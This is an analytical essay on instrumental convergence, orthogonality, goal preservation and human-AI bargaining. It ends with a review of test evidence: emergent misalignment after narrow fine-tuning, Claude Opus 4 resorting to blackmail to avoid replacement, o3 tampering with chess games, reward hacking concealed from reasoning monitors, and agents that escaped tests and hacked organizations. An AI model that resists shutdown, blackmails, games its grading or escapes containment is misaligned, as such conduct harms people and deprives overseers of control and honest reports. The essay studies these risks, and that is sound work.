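The simplest of these results is easy to prove. An agent in the larger position can do everything it could do in the smaller one, so it never does worse by choosing the larger. For some possible goals the extra lottery is better than all the others, and regularity means that such goals have a probability above zero, so the agent is more likely to choose the larger position. In the four-outcome example, option 2 does not include A, so it is larger only after relabelling. The general theorem guarantees that the probability of choosing option 2 is at least 1/2, and the actual probability is 3/4.

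These results give some support to Bostrom's list. A living agent could do nothing, which would have roughly the same effect on the world as being dead, so survival offers every option that death does and usually more. Free information never takes away an option, because the agent can ignore it. I. J. Good proved a related theorem, that free information never has negative value. And if money or energy raised an agent's chance of success at anything it tried, the agent would certainly prefer more of it. Tarsney admits that this idealizes a good deal.

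Gallow and Tarsney's apparent disagreement about survival comes from their different models. Tarsney's agent cares only about the final outcome, so "alive and doing nothing" can count as the same result as "dead". Gallow's agent, Sia, might care about the difference, and might even want to die. Tarsney discusses a similar complication, an agent with a strong aversion to seeking power, and accepts that it would rule out certainty. But he argues that if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it.

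Many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose again that there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and get the other three with probability 1/3 each. Another lets it raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 expects 1/3 and 1/2. So the first agent prefers the position that lets it rule out the worst outcome, while the second prefers the one that lets it make the best outcome more likely. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown in his sense.

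Power in his sense can also be gained without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People have reason to fear a machine's power only if its goals differ from theirs and one side can block the other.

### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

A prediction of catastrophe needs more than the usefulness of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

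1. Certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second when he states the convergence thesis. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim is stronger still, since very few of the many people who want to be paid every month also want to rule the world.

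In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin doubts even the first claim. He argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that philosophers' existing accounts undermine the worrying conclusions.

Thorstad's bank example shows that the second claim does not follow from the first, but it is less reassuring about a machine with unknown goals. He leaves the bank alone because some of his goals concern other people, and we could not assume the same of the machine without knowing something about its goals. Having several goals would not be enough, because a machine that wanted to calculate digits of pi, make paperclips and count all the sand on Boracay could use the world's electricity for all three and would have no reason to leave any for us.

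Thorstad also criticizes a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which resembles the four-outcome example. They imagine an agent that can enter one of two rooms, each with several states to move between, or shut down and stay in a single state forever. They show that most ways of shuffling the agent's rewards among the states make it better to enter a room. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the rewards make it better to go there.

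This result implies that we could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If we reject it, presumably because an agent would see that counting 50 sheep is much like counting 51, we shouldn't trust the count of states in the original theorem either. This is a good objection to predictions that rely only on counting. The 99% in the four-outcome example has the same weakness, since it depends on the 99 outcomes differing in ways the agent cares about. The objection is much weaker against the upper half of Tarsney's table, where the larger position includes everything the smaller one offers.

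Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about real agents by shuffling their values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most of the possible shuffles would make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before. The same might be true of a machine that has learned reasonably well from reasonable training.

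Thorstad's point may well be right, but it relies on knowledge of how a machine got its goals. Someone who accepts it no longer thinks that the goals are unknown in the sense that Gallow and Tarsney assume, and needs evidence about training to defend that view.

### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Goal preservation matters because it could prevent people from correcting a mistake. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, most goals are easier to achieve if you don't let others change them, so an AI with a bad goal would have a reason to resist developers who tried to replace that goal. Shutdown raises a similar problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop people from pressing a shutdown button or try to get them to press it. Without knowing an agent's goals,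 we could not predict which of these it would try to do.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines it as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent never violates this requirement by giving up a goal, because it has not yet failed to achieve the goal while it has it, and once it gives the goal up, any failure concerns a goal it no longer has.

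A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and no longer cares on the second, so Southan and colleagues have to say that she is never irrational. The critic thinks her mistake is deciding not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she is choosing not to have one.

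Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that while an agent still has a goal, it can't yet have failed to achieve it by abandoning it. But being irrational about means is different from failing. Someone who leaves home too late to catch a flight is irrational before the plane departs. So the critic seems to be right about Marian.

Part of the disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips a day and can decide today to want cakes from tomorrow. There are at least three ways it could evaluate this change over two days:

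- If it counts only today's paperclips, it gets ten either way and doesn't mind changing.
- If it judges both days by the goal it has now, it expects 20 paperclips if it keeps the goal and ten if it changes, so it keeps the goal.
- If it judges each day by whatever goal it will have on that day, it would like to switch to something very easy to satisfy.

Bostrom's prediction holds for an agent that judges the whole future by its present goal. Rationality alone may not require this, but people who want a machine to finish long projects have a reason to build one that does it. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. He describes the paper's target as narrow and says the paper makes no prediction about what an agent will do.

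### Minds without a single fixed goal

All these arguments assume that the agent has a stable ranking of outcomes, which people often lack. The philosopher Brian Kim draws on research suggesting that we construct many of our preferences on the spot for each decision. A machine that worked like this would have no fixed ranking to protect, and knowing what it wanted one day might not help much in predicting what it would want the next.

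Omohundro argues that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip and never ending up better off. He expects a self-improving machine to find and remove such inconsistencies until it behaves like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

Optimization probably doesn't have to make an agent consistent. Bostrom points out that an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and may save effort. Tarsney shares this doubt, although Tarsney's theorems all assume a consistent agent. But a machine can cause trouble without keeping one goal for life. If it pursues a task consistently for a week, it has a reason during that week to avoid interruptions and gather what the task requires.

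### The prediction for a coherent planner

Suppose an agent ranks outcomes consistently, judges the whole future by its present goal, and might have any goal at all. It will probably keep its options open if doing so requires no sacrifice, and it will certainly take anything that would improve its chances under every possible goal. It will usually avoid changes to its goals. The claim that we can predict nothing about such an agent is therefore false. But we can't predict its attitude to people this way, and the predictions apply only to choices that require no sacrifice.

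We can estimate how much costs matter by adding risk to the four-outcome example. Suppose the agent's value for each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. (Ignorance does not force this assumption on us, and other assumptions give other numbers.) The agent can accept one certain outcome, or it can make a bid for power. The bid succeeds with probability p and lets the agent choose from n other outcomes. If the bid fails, the agent gets something worth 0. Then:

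probability that the agent makes the bid = p × n/(n + 1)

With three outcomes and no risk, this gives the original probability of 3/4. If the bid succeeds only half the time, the probability falls to 3/8. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, the agent tries it less than 1% of the time, however many outcomes success would open up. A better alternative to the bid also reduces the danger. If the agent could choose from three outcomes without making a bid, it would make one with a 50% chance of success at most one time in eight.

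In a world where many parties have similar strength, p would be low for most attempts to seize control. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how agents behave in such a world, because pursuing power there is risky and rules out other things they might want, such as a quiet life. The prediction is much stronger for a machine with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Then p is close to 1, n is enormous, and the formula gives a probability close to 1. A machine could therefore leave people alone for years while it was weak and turn on them once it was strong enough, without any change in its goals.

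## Reasons to expect cooperation

A machine strong enough to turn on people would do so only if it still had a goal that conflicted with theirs and would gain more from fighting them than from dealing with them. Neither condition is certain to hold. A highly intelligent machine might think about its goals and adopt better ones. It might gain more from trade than from war. Or it might have learned from human writing to care about people, in which case the conflict would never arise. Any one of these would be enough for a given machine to cooperate.

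### Reflection on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the singularity claim is true of general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities, while the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

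Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. A machine that greatly exceeded human performance in virtually every domain should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect it to stay devoted to paperclips.

If both are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would get out of control. A chess program picks good moves but has no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot, which tries to stop people from unplugging it, has to consider its situation outside the game. Müller and Cannon think that a machine able to do this could also consider whether chess is worth playing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to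 lose a battle to win the war.

The example of the general seems to support their opponents better. When she gives up a battle to win the war, she changes her plan but not her goal. She could be excellent at this without asking whether the war is just. Similarly, a machine could discover that power stations affect its chess results without questioning whether chess matters. To be dangerous, it needs a broad understanding of the world, but it does not obviously need to question its final goal.

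Müller and Cannon would call this line arbitrary. They imagine a superintelligent version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. On the standard account, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

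### Why a machine might reflect and not change

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts but would not accept them all. Intelligence includes the ability to reject falsehoods, so greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. To a machine that values only Go victories, "killing all humans has negative utility" means that the killing would lead to fewer victories, which is false if the number would be the same either way. If the machine instead took the claim in a human sense, as meaning that the killing would leave less pleasure and more suffering in the world, it might agree but would have no reason to care.

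Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a generally intelligent machine might keep a bizarre goal, and think human experience counts against each. Häggström disagrees about one and is unsure about another.

| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | No, because a superintelligence has every human cognitive ability |
| It can reflect on them but doesn't | It would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals. How often it would reflect on its final goal is unclear and may depend on its design |
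| It reflects but never revises its final goal | Nearly always true, because it would judge any new goal by its present one |
| It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one | No, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

A paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch its goal to preserving ecosystems would choose the goal that led to more paperclips, so it would normally keep its own. Häggström allows exceptions when another agent is involved. He imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy the maximiser unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips if it does. The maximiser would agree because switching would lead to more paperclips.

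The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if the machine stopped making paperclips for that reason, its goal had been to make them until it found something worthier, not simply to make them. He concedes that this is slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of the simpler kind. His answer also suggests that the machine would be hard to predict, because both goals would produce the same behaviour until it found something worthier.

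Häggström seems to be right about a machine that judges everything by one fixed goal. His reply works less well for a machine that starts, as people do, with a jumble of motives. He attributes some of our flexibility to confusion about what our final goals are, if we even have any. A machine that learned from human writing might be just as confused, so reflection could change it a great deal. But it would have to reflect using the motives it already had, and people have reasoned their way into fanaticism as well as out of it.

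Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility in which reflection leads a machine to one of several stable goals, depending on its starting point. Developers would then have to find out which starting points lead to good ones.

### Moral truth

Reflection would protect people more reliably if it led every intelligent machine to the same correct morality. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. Even if they are right, Häggström points out, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute every part of it and Häggström is sceptical, but he accepts that most of his defence fails if it is true.

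Even then, people might not be safe. Suppose the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. Human brains are probably very inefficient at producing it, so a machine would have a moral reason to replace us with "hedonium", Bostrom's term for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and almost everything else in the accessible universe becomes hedonium. Müller and Cannon also think that a superintelligence might find good arguments for human extinction. They doubt that "risk" would then be the right word, though most people would probably still want to be warned.

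The definition of intelligence matters most in this part of the debate. If "superintelligent" refers only to skill at finding means, calling a machine superintelligent implies nothing about its final goals. If the word also covers performance in ethical reasoning, a superintelligent machine could write better moral philosophy than any person and still not act on it. If it requires acting on moral insight, a superintelligent machine would be good by definition, but people would have to check a machine's conduct before calling it superintelligent. A machine that failed this check might still be able to take over the power grid. A better definition would stop people from switching between these meanings, as Müller and Cannon want, but it would not make any machine safer. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

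### Gains from trade

A machine with no moral interest in people might still find them useful. The usual reason for thinking so is comparative advantage, an idea associated with the economist David Ricardo. It implies that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a person can make 1 unit of food or 2 machine parts, and an AI can make 100 units of either. To make one part, the AI gives up one unit of food, while the person gives up only half a unit. Both therefore gain if the person trades parts to the AI for between half a unit and one unit of food each.

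Suppose each part sells for three-quarters of a unit of food. In ten hours, the person makes 20 parts and sells them for 15 units, when they could have grown only 10. The AI pays 15 units for parts that would have cost it 20. Each gains 5 units.

The AI can produce 5 units of food in three minutes. If negotiating with the person and checking the parts takes it longer than that, it will do better to make the parts itself. The person's parts can also lose most of their value. If the AI learns to make 10,000 parts an hour, it gives up only a hundredth of a unit of food for each part it makes, so the person's 20 parts will fetch at most a fifth of a unit. The person would then do better to go back to growing food, but they need land to do that.

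Suppose the person needs one plot of land for housing and food, and the AI could earn the equivalent of 50 units of food a day by covering that plot with solar panels. The AI gains 5 units a day by trading with the person. If it took the land and lost the trade, it would be 45 units a day better off, minus whatever it lost in taking the land. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with the person rather than leave them alone, but not to trade rather than steal.

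Yudkowsky makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Ricardo's law did not stop horses from being sent to glue factories when cars arrived. It also did not guarantee that Europeans would get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could be worth more than its owners' labour. A superintelligence might likewise gain more from using the sunlight that reaches Earth than from leaving it to humans and trading with them.

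*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are in a better position than horses were because they can use new technology to become more productive, and because they own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make. This is a reasonable argument about wages in a society where people are still in charge, although a reply in the article's discussion points out that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough pay to live on. The argument doesn't hold if the AIs can take what they want, because then people will own the AIs and the land only as long as the AIs allow it.

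### Deterrence

People could try to make theft not worth the losses it would bring. In the example, the AI would leave the plot alone if taking it meant losing more than the equivalent of 45 units of food a day. States often coexist this way. Rory Svarc, a critic of pessimism about AI, points out that states frequently have conflicting goals without destroying one another, and that a power-seeking state may still give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

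Svarc was criticizing work by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might survive AI. They are sympathetic to the comparison with states but see two differences. States deter each other because each can do the other serious harm, but people may be unable to threaten a vastly more powerful AI. The period at issue is also thousands of years, and states might well cause extinction over that long too. The comparison is therefore encouraging about machines of roughly human power, but much less so about superintelligence.

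Other AIs might deter a hostile AI for us. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model of this. Suppose, for example, that each superintelligent AI has a 40% chance of sharing human values. If there is only one, humanity has a 40% chance of survival. If there are many, about 40% of them will share human values, and those AIs should end up with about 40% of the resources as long as all the AIs bargain instead of fighting. Humanity then survives, and most people would prefer a guaranteed 40% of the resources to a 40% chance of getting all of them.

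Cappelen and colleagues list several ways this could go wrong. The AIs might fight, the hostile ones might easily kill people despite the friendly ones, and safety measures might make the friendly ones less capable. The model also treats each AI's values as independent of the others'. If companies train their systems in similar ways, one mistake could affect nearly all of them, and having many AIs would then be little safer than having one.

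### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to use the law to make peace more profitable than war. They are concerned with AIs of very roughly human-level power that make long-term plans and have goals that conflict with ours. Under current law such an AI is property. Its owner can shut it down or retrain it at any time, which gives it a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown and retraining as attacks, and illustrate the situation with these payoffs:

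| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People hold back | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

A contract not to attack would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein note that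 corporations and nation-states already have rights like these.

Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect on people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less religious conflict today in places where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies were all human, and far closer in power than people and an advanced AI might be.

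Trade also makes peace possible in the model, but not certain. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by trading. If both sides expect 2,000 trades, worth a total of 6,000 to each side, trading is better only if the other side is less than 50% likely to attack.

The result also requires a lot of patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of giving future gains less weight, and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only up to a point. Suppose that after each trade there is a probability d that the relationship ends, perhaps because the owner replaces the AI with a newer model. Then:

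expected value of trading = 3/d

This is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that is about a 20% chance of replacement per year. If an AI thought its owner had an even chance of replacing it each year, it would do better to attack people who were holding back, no matter how many trades the law allowed. Larger or more frequent trades would relax this limit, as would legal protection against replacement. Cappelen and colleagues make the related point that constantly replacing and exploiting AIs would make an AI's desire for power or survival more likely to end in catastrophe.

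Rights might also help AIs grow rich and powerful enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, partly because an AI with property has something to lose, so the law can deter it with fines. They accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing to offer, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may not need us. They expect human labour to stay valuable for longer than many assume. But part of their case is comparative advantage, which does not protect people whose land is worth more than their work. Legal rights seem most useful while AIs are dangerous but could still lose a war.

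### Promises that outlast weakness

A peace agreement would be worth more if the AI could prove that it would keep its word. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might do this by changing its own goals. In the paper's example, a paperclip maximiser realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and about what its programmers want, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off. It still cares about what they want when it later becomes powerful enough to do as it likes.

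This change to the machine's goals would last, whereas trade and deterrence protect people only while the machine has something to gain or lose. But the change works only if people can see that the machine has made it. The tools for reading a model's activations are not yet reliable enough for that, so an AI could not prove much to us even if it tried. Miller and colleagues add that an AI that is by far the most powerful agent has no reason to change its goals for others' benefit. If it became that powerful quickly, it would probably never make the change.

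### Values learned from people

This bargaining would be unnecessary if AI systems had already acquired human values. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have acquired them, and that they have no drive of their own to dominate anyone. Animals compete for food and status because natural selection eliminated those that failed to survive and reproduce. But developers and users keep the language models that are useful to them, so Heylighen expects selection to make these models helpful rather than ambitious.

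Models also learn values along with facts, because human writing is full of both. If a user asks a model to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will very probably add something like "morally wrong". If a user asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will look for steps that seem plausible given what people have written, which would not include feeding people into the machinery.

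Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. The thesis is about what is possible, so facts about one type of system can't refute it. But if the systems people build get their abilities and values from the same texts, we have a reason to expect them to share some of our values, even if a paperclip maximiser is possible.

Heylighen also argues that a machine with a single overriding goal would not work. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, far too many to check, and the real world offers many more possibilities. He thinks that an intelligent agent therefore needs a wide range of values to tell it what is relevant, and that an agent obsessed with paperclips would get lost among its options. This goes too far, because Deep Blue had a single goal and beat the world champion without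 checking every sequence. It could estimate which positions were promising. A machine does need a good sense of what is relevant to its goal, but it could acquire one even if the goal were terrible.

Learning from people could also make a machine less cooperative, because human writing records how people treat weaker species, such as the pigs in Eden's example. A machine that learned our values faithfully might treat us the same way.

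A machine also doesn't need an evolved survival instinct to resist shutdown, since almost any long task gives it an instrumental reason to stay on. Heylighen answers that a language model chooses its intermediate steps because they are plausible, and doesn't search for the ones that would best serve the goal. This is probably truer of a model that mostly imitates text than of one rewarded for results. Plausible steps can also be harmful, since stories about people are full of wrongdoing. Cappelen and colleagues mention a test in which a version of Claude attempted to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down, as a desperate character in a thriller might.

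Heylighen accepts that selection by users can make models sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users instead of helping them, because people like agreement and praise. He cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions, and some of these cases ended in psychosis or suicide. If a man believes his neighbours are spying on him, a chatbot that agrees may get a better rating than one that suggests he see a doctor.

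Winning approval differs from helping people when a user is mistaken, or when the model understands the effects of its work better than the people who rate it. A superintelligence would understand those effects better than its raters most of the time, so its popularity with users would be poor evidence that it cared about them.

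## How current AI systems behave toward people, and what tests can show

Evidence about how AI systems treat people comes from tests as well as from the systems' popularity. Researchers put models in situations where the easiest way to succeed is to harm someone or break the rules. Some models have threatened people or cheated, while others have done neither. It is harder to tell what these results show about a model's goals or about how a stronger system would behave.

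### Malicious answers after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some of these answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers discovered this by accident and called it emergent misalignment.

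Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong answers about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on good advice did not become malicious.

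Wang and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after the training to find out what had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. The feature with the most control over the malicious answers was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made that model malicious too, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies' activations made them behave better.

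Their explanation is that the training strengthens a villain the model has learned to imitate. A villain is more likely than an honest adviser to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening the villain makes the bad answers more probable, along with the villain's other habits. The effect also appeared when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, only by giving higher scores to wrong answers. A score contains far less information than thousands of written examples, which suggests that the model already had a malicious character for training to strengthen. Models trained this way sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

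Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers with the same content did. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related result for text in a model's prompt. The rate of misalignment was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when eight harmful answers appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies than when the same words appeared as documents. Misalignment therefore seems to depend less on whether the text describes bad conduct than on whether it presents that conduct as the assistant's own.

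Other researchers doubt that the model turns into a villain. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 chatbot prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer and measured how far each was from the training examples, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil (−1 would mean that distance predicted the ranking perfectly). When they instead told a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference. They also found that rewriting training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half, although the content was the same.

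These results count against a complete change of character, but a villain could still be part of the explanation if it appears more in some situations than others. The change inside the model is also not always the same, which is harder to reconcile with the villain theory. Li and colleagues identified the direction in a model's activations that was associated with misalignment after training on insecure code. When they removed that direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice, the copy became more misaligned.

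The effect is also less common than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. They also point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing the answers. These questions gave a misalignment rate of 20%, compared with 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance.

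Where the effect did occur, the models' answers could be violent. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life. But the misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task. In five cases out of seven, the researchers could avoid it by stopping training early, with the model keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

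All these scores depend on AI graders, which are only moderately reliable. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.6 between their grader's scores and human ones.

Emergent misalignment weakens the argument that hostility is too specific a final goal to be likely. The argument is reasonable for a goal picked at random, but human writing is full of characters who want to hurt people, so a language model can learn to imitate one without anybody specifying the goal. The experiments also count against the strong form of step 3, the claim that we have no evidence about a machine's attitude. Nobody foresaw the first result, but researchers can now predict fairly well which prompts will get malicious answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations from before the fine-tuning help to predict how a model will do on particular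 questions afterwards.

### Blackmail in a staged scenario

Other tests check for hostile acts in models not trained on bad examples. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs.

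Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model had little choice but to use the secret or accept its replacement, so the result does not mean that the model would blackmail 84% of the people who tried to replace it. Revealing the affair in emails just before the replacement also strongly hinted that blackmail should come next. Still, the test shows that the model could work out that a threat might save it, and that its safety training did not reliably prevent it from making one.

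*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that this newer Google model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. This result is not directly comparable to the blackmail result because the companies, models and temptations were all different. Improvement on the blackmail test itself would also be hard to interpret. The test was in the news, so later models have probably learned about it from their training text, and a model could learn to pass it without becoming less likely to make threats in general.

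### Cheating and hidden shortcuts

Models also cheat at tasks without showing any ill will. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won by playing normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to cheat in 36% of 123 runs.

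Unlike Deep Blue, a language model that can operate a computer has ways to win besides moving pieces, so it is more like Omohundro's imaginary chess robot. Ward thinks nothing malfunctioned, because the models pursued the objective they were given. A critic could add that the task was impossible to do honestly, so a model might reasonably have treated cheating as part of the puzzle. That is a fair excuse in a chess game, but the same behavior would be dangerous in a model managing a company's accounts.

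When a model gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, researchers call it reward hacking. For example, a programming model might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Reward hacking seems distinct from malice but not entirely separate from it. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test for malicious answers, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

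One way to catch reward hacking is to read a model's written reasoning, where it may openly discuss the shortcut. An accident at Google shows how developers can spoil this evidence. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage quoted in Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

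| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words to do with hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 is about 4.1). In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned hacks.

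This was one small run, and the size of the effect may differ in larger models. But the direction is what we should expect, because training discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts more effectively than it discouraged the model from taking them. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. They add that, in rare cases, Argon itself tried to game its grading during training.

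Models sometimes ignore what people meant by an instruction, as when they cheat at chess or on a coding exercise. Such cheating hurts hardly anyone, so it doesn't show whether a model would also ignore people's welfare. To find that out, researchers need cases in which a shortcut would harm someone.

### Agents that left their tests

In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had left a test and hacked three outside organizations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes further disclosures by OpenAI and the UK government's AI safety lab on a single day in August. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic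 and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the agents in the UK evaluation ran on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

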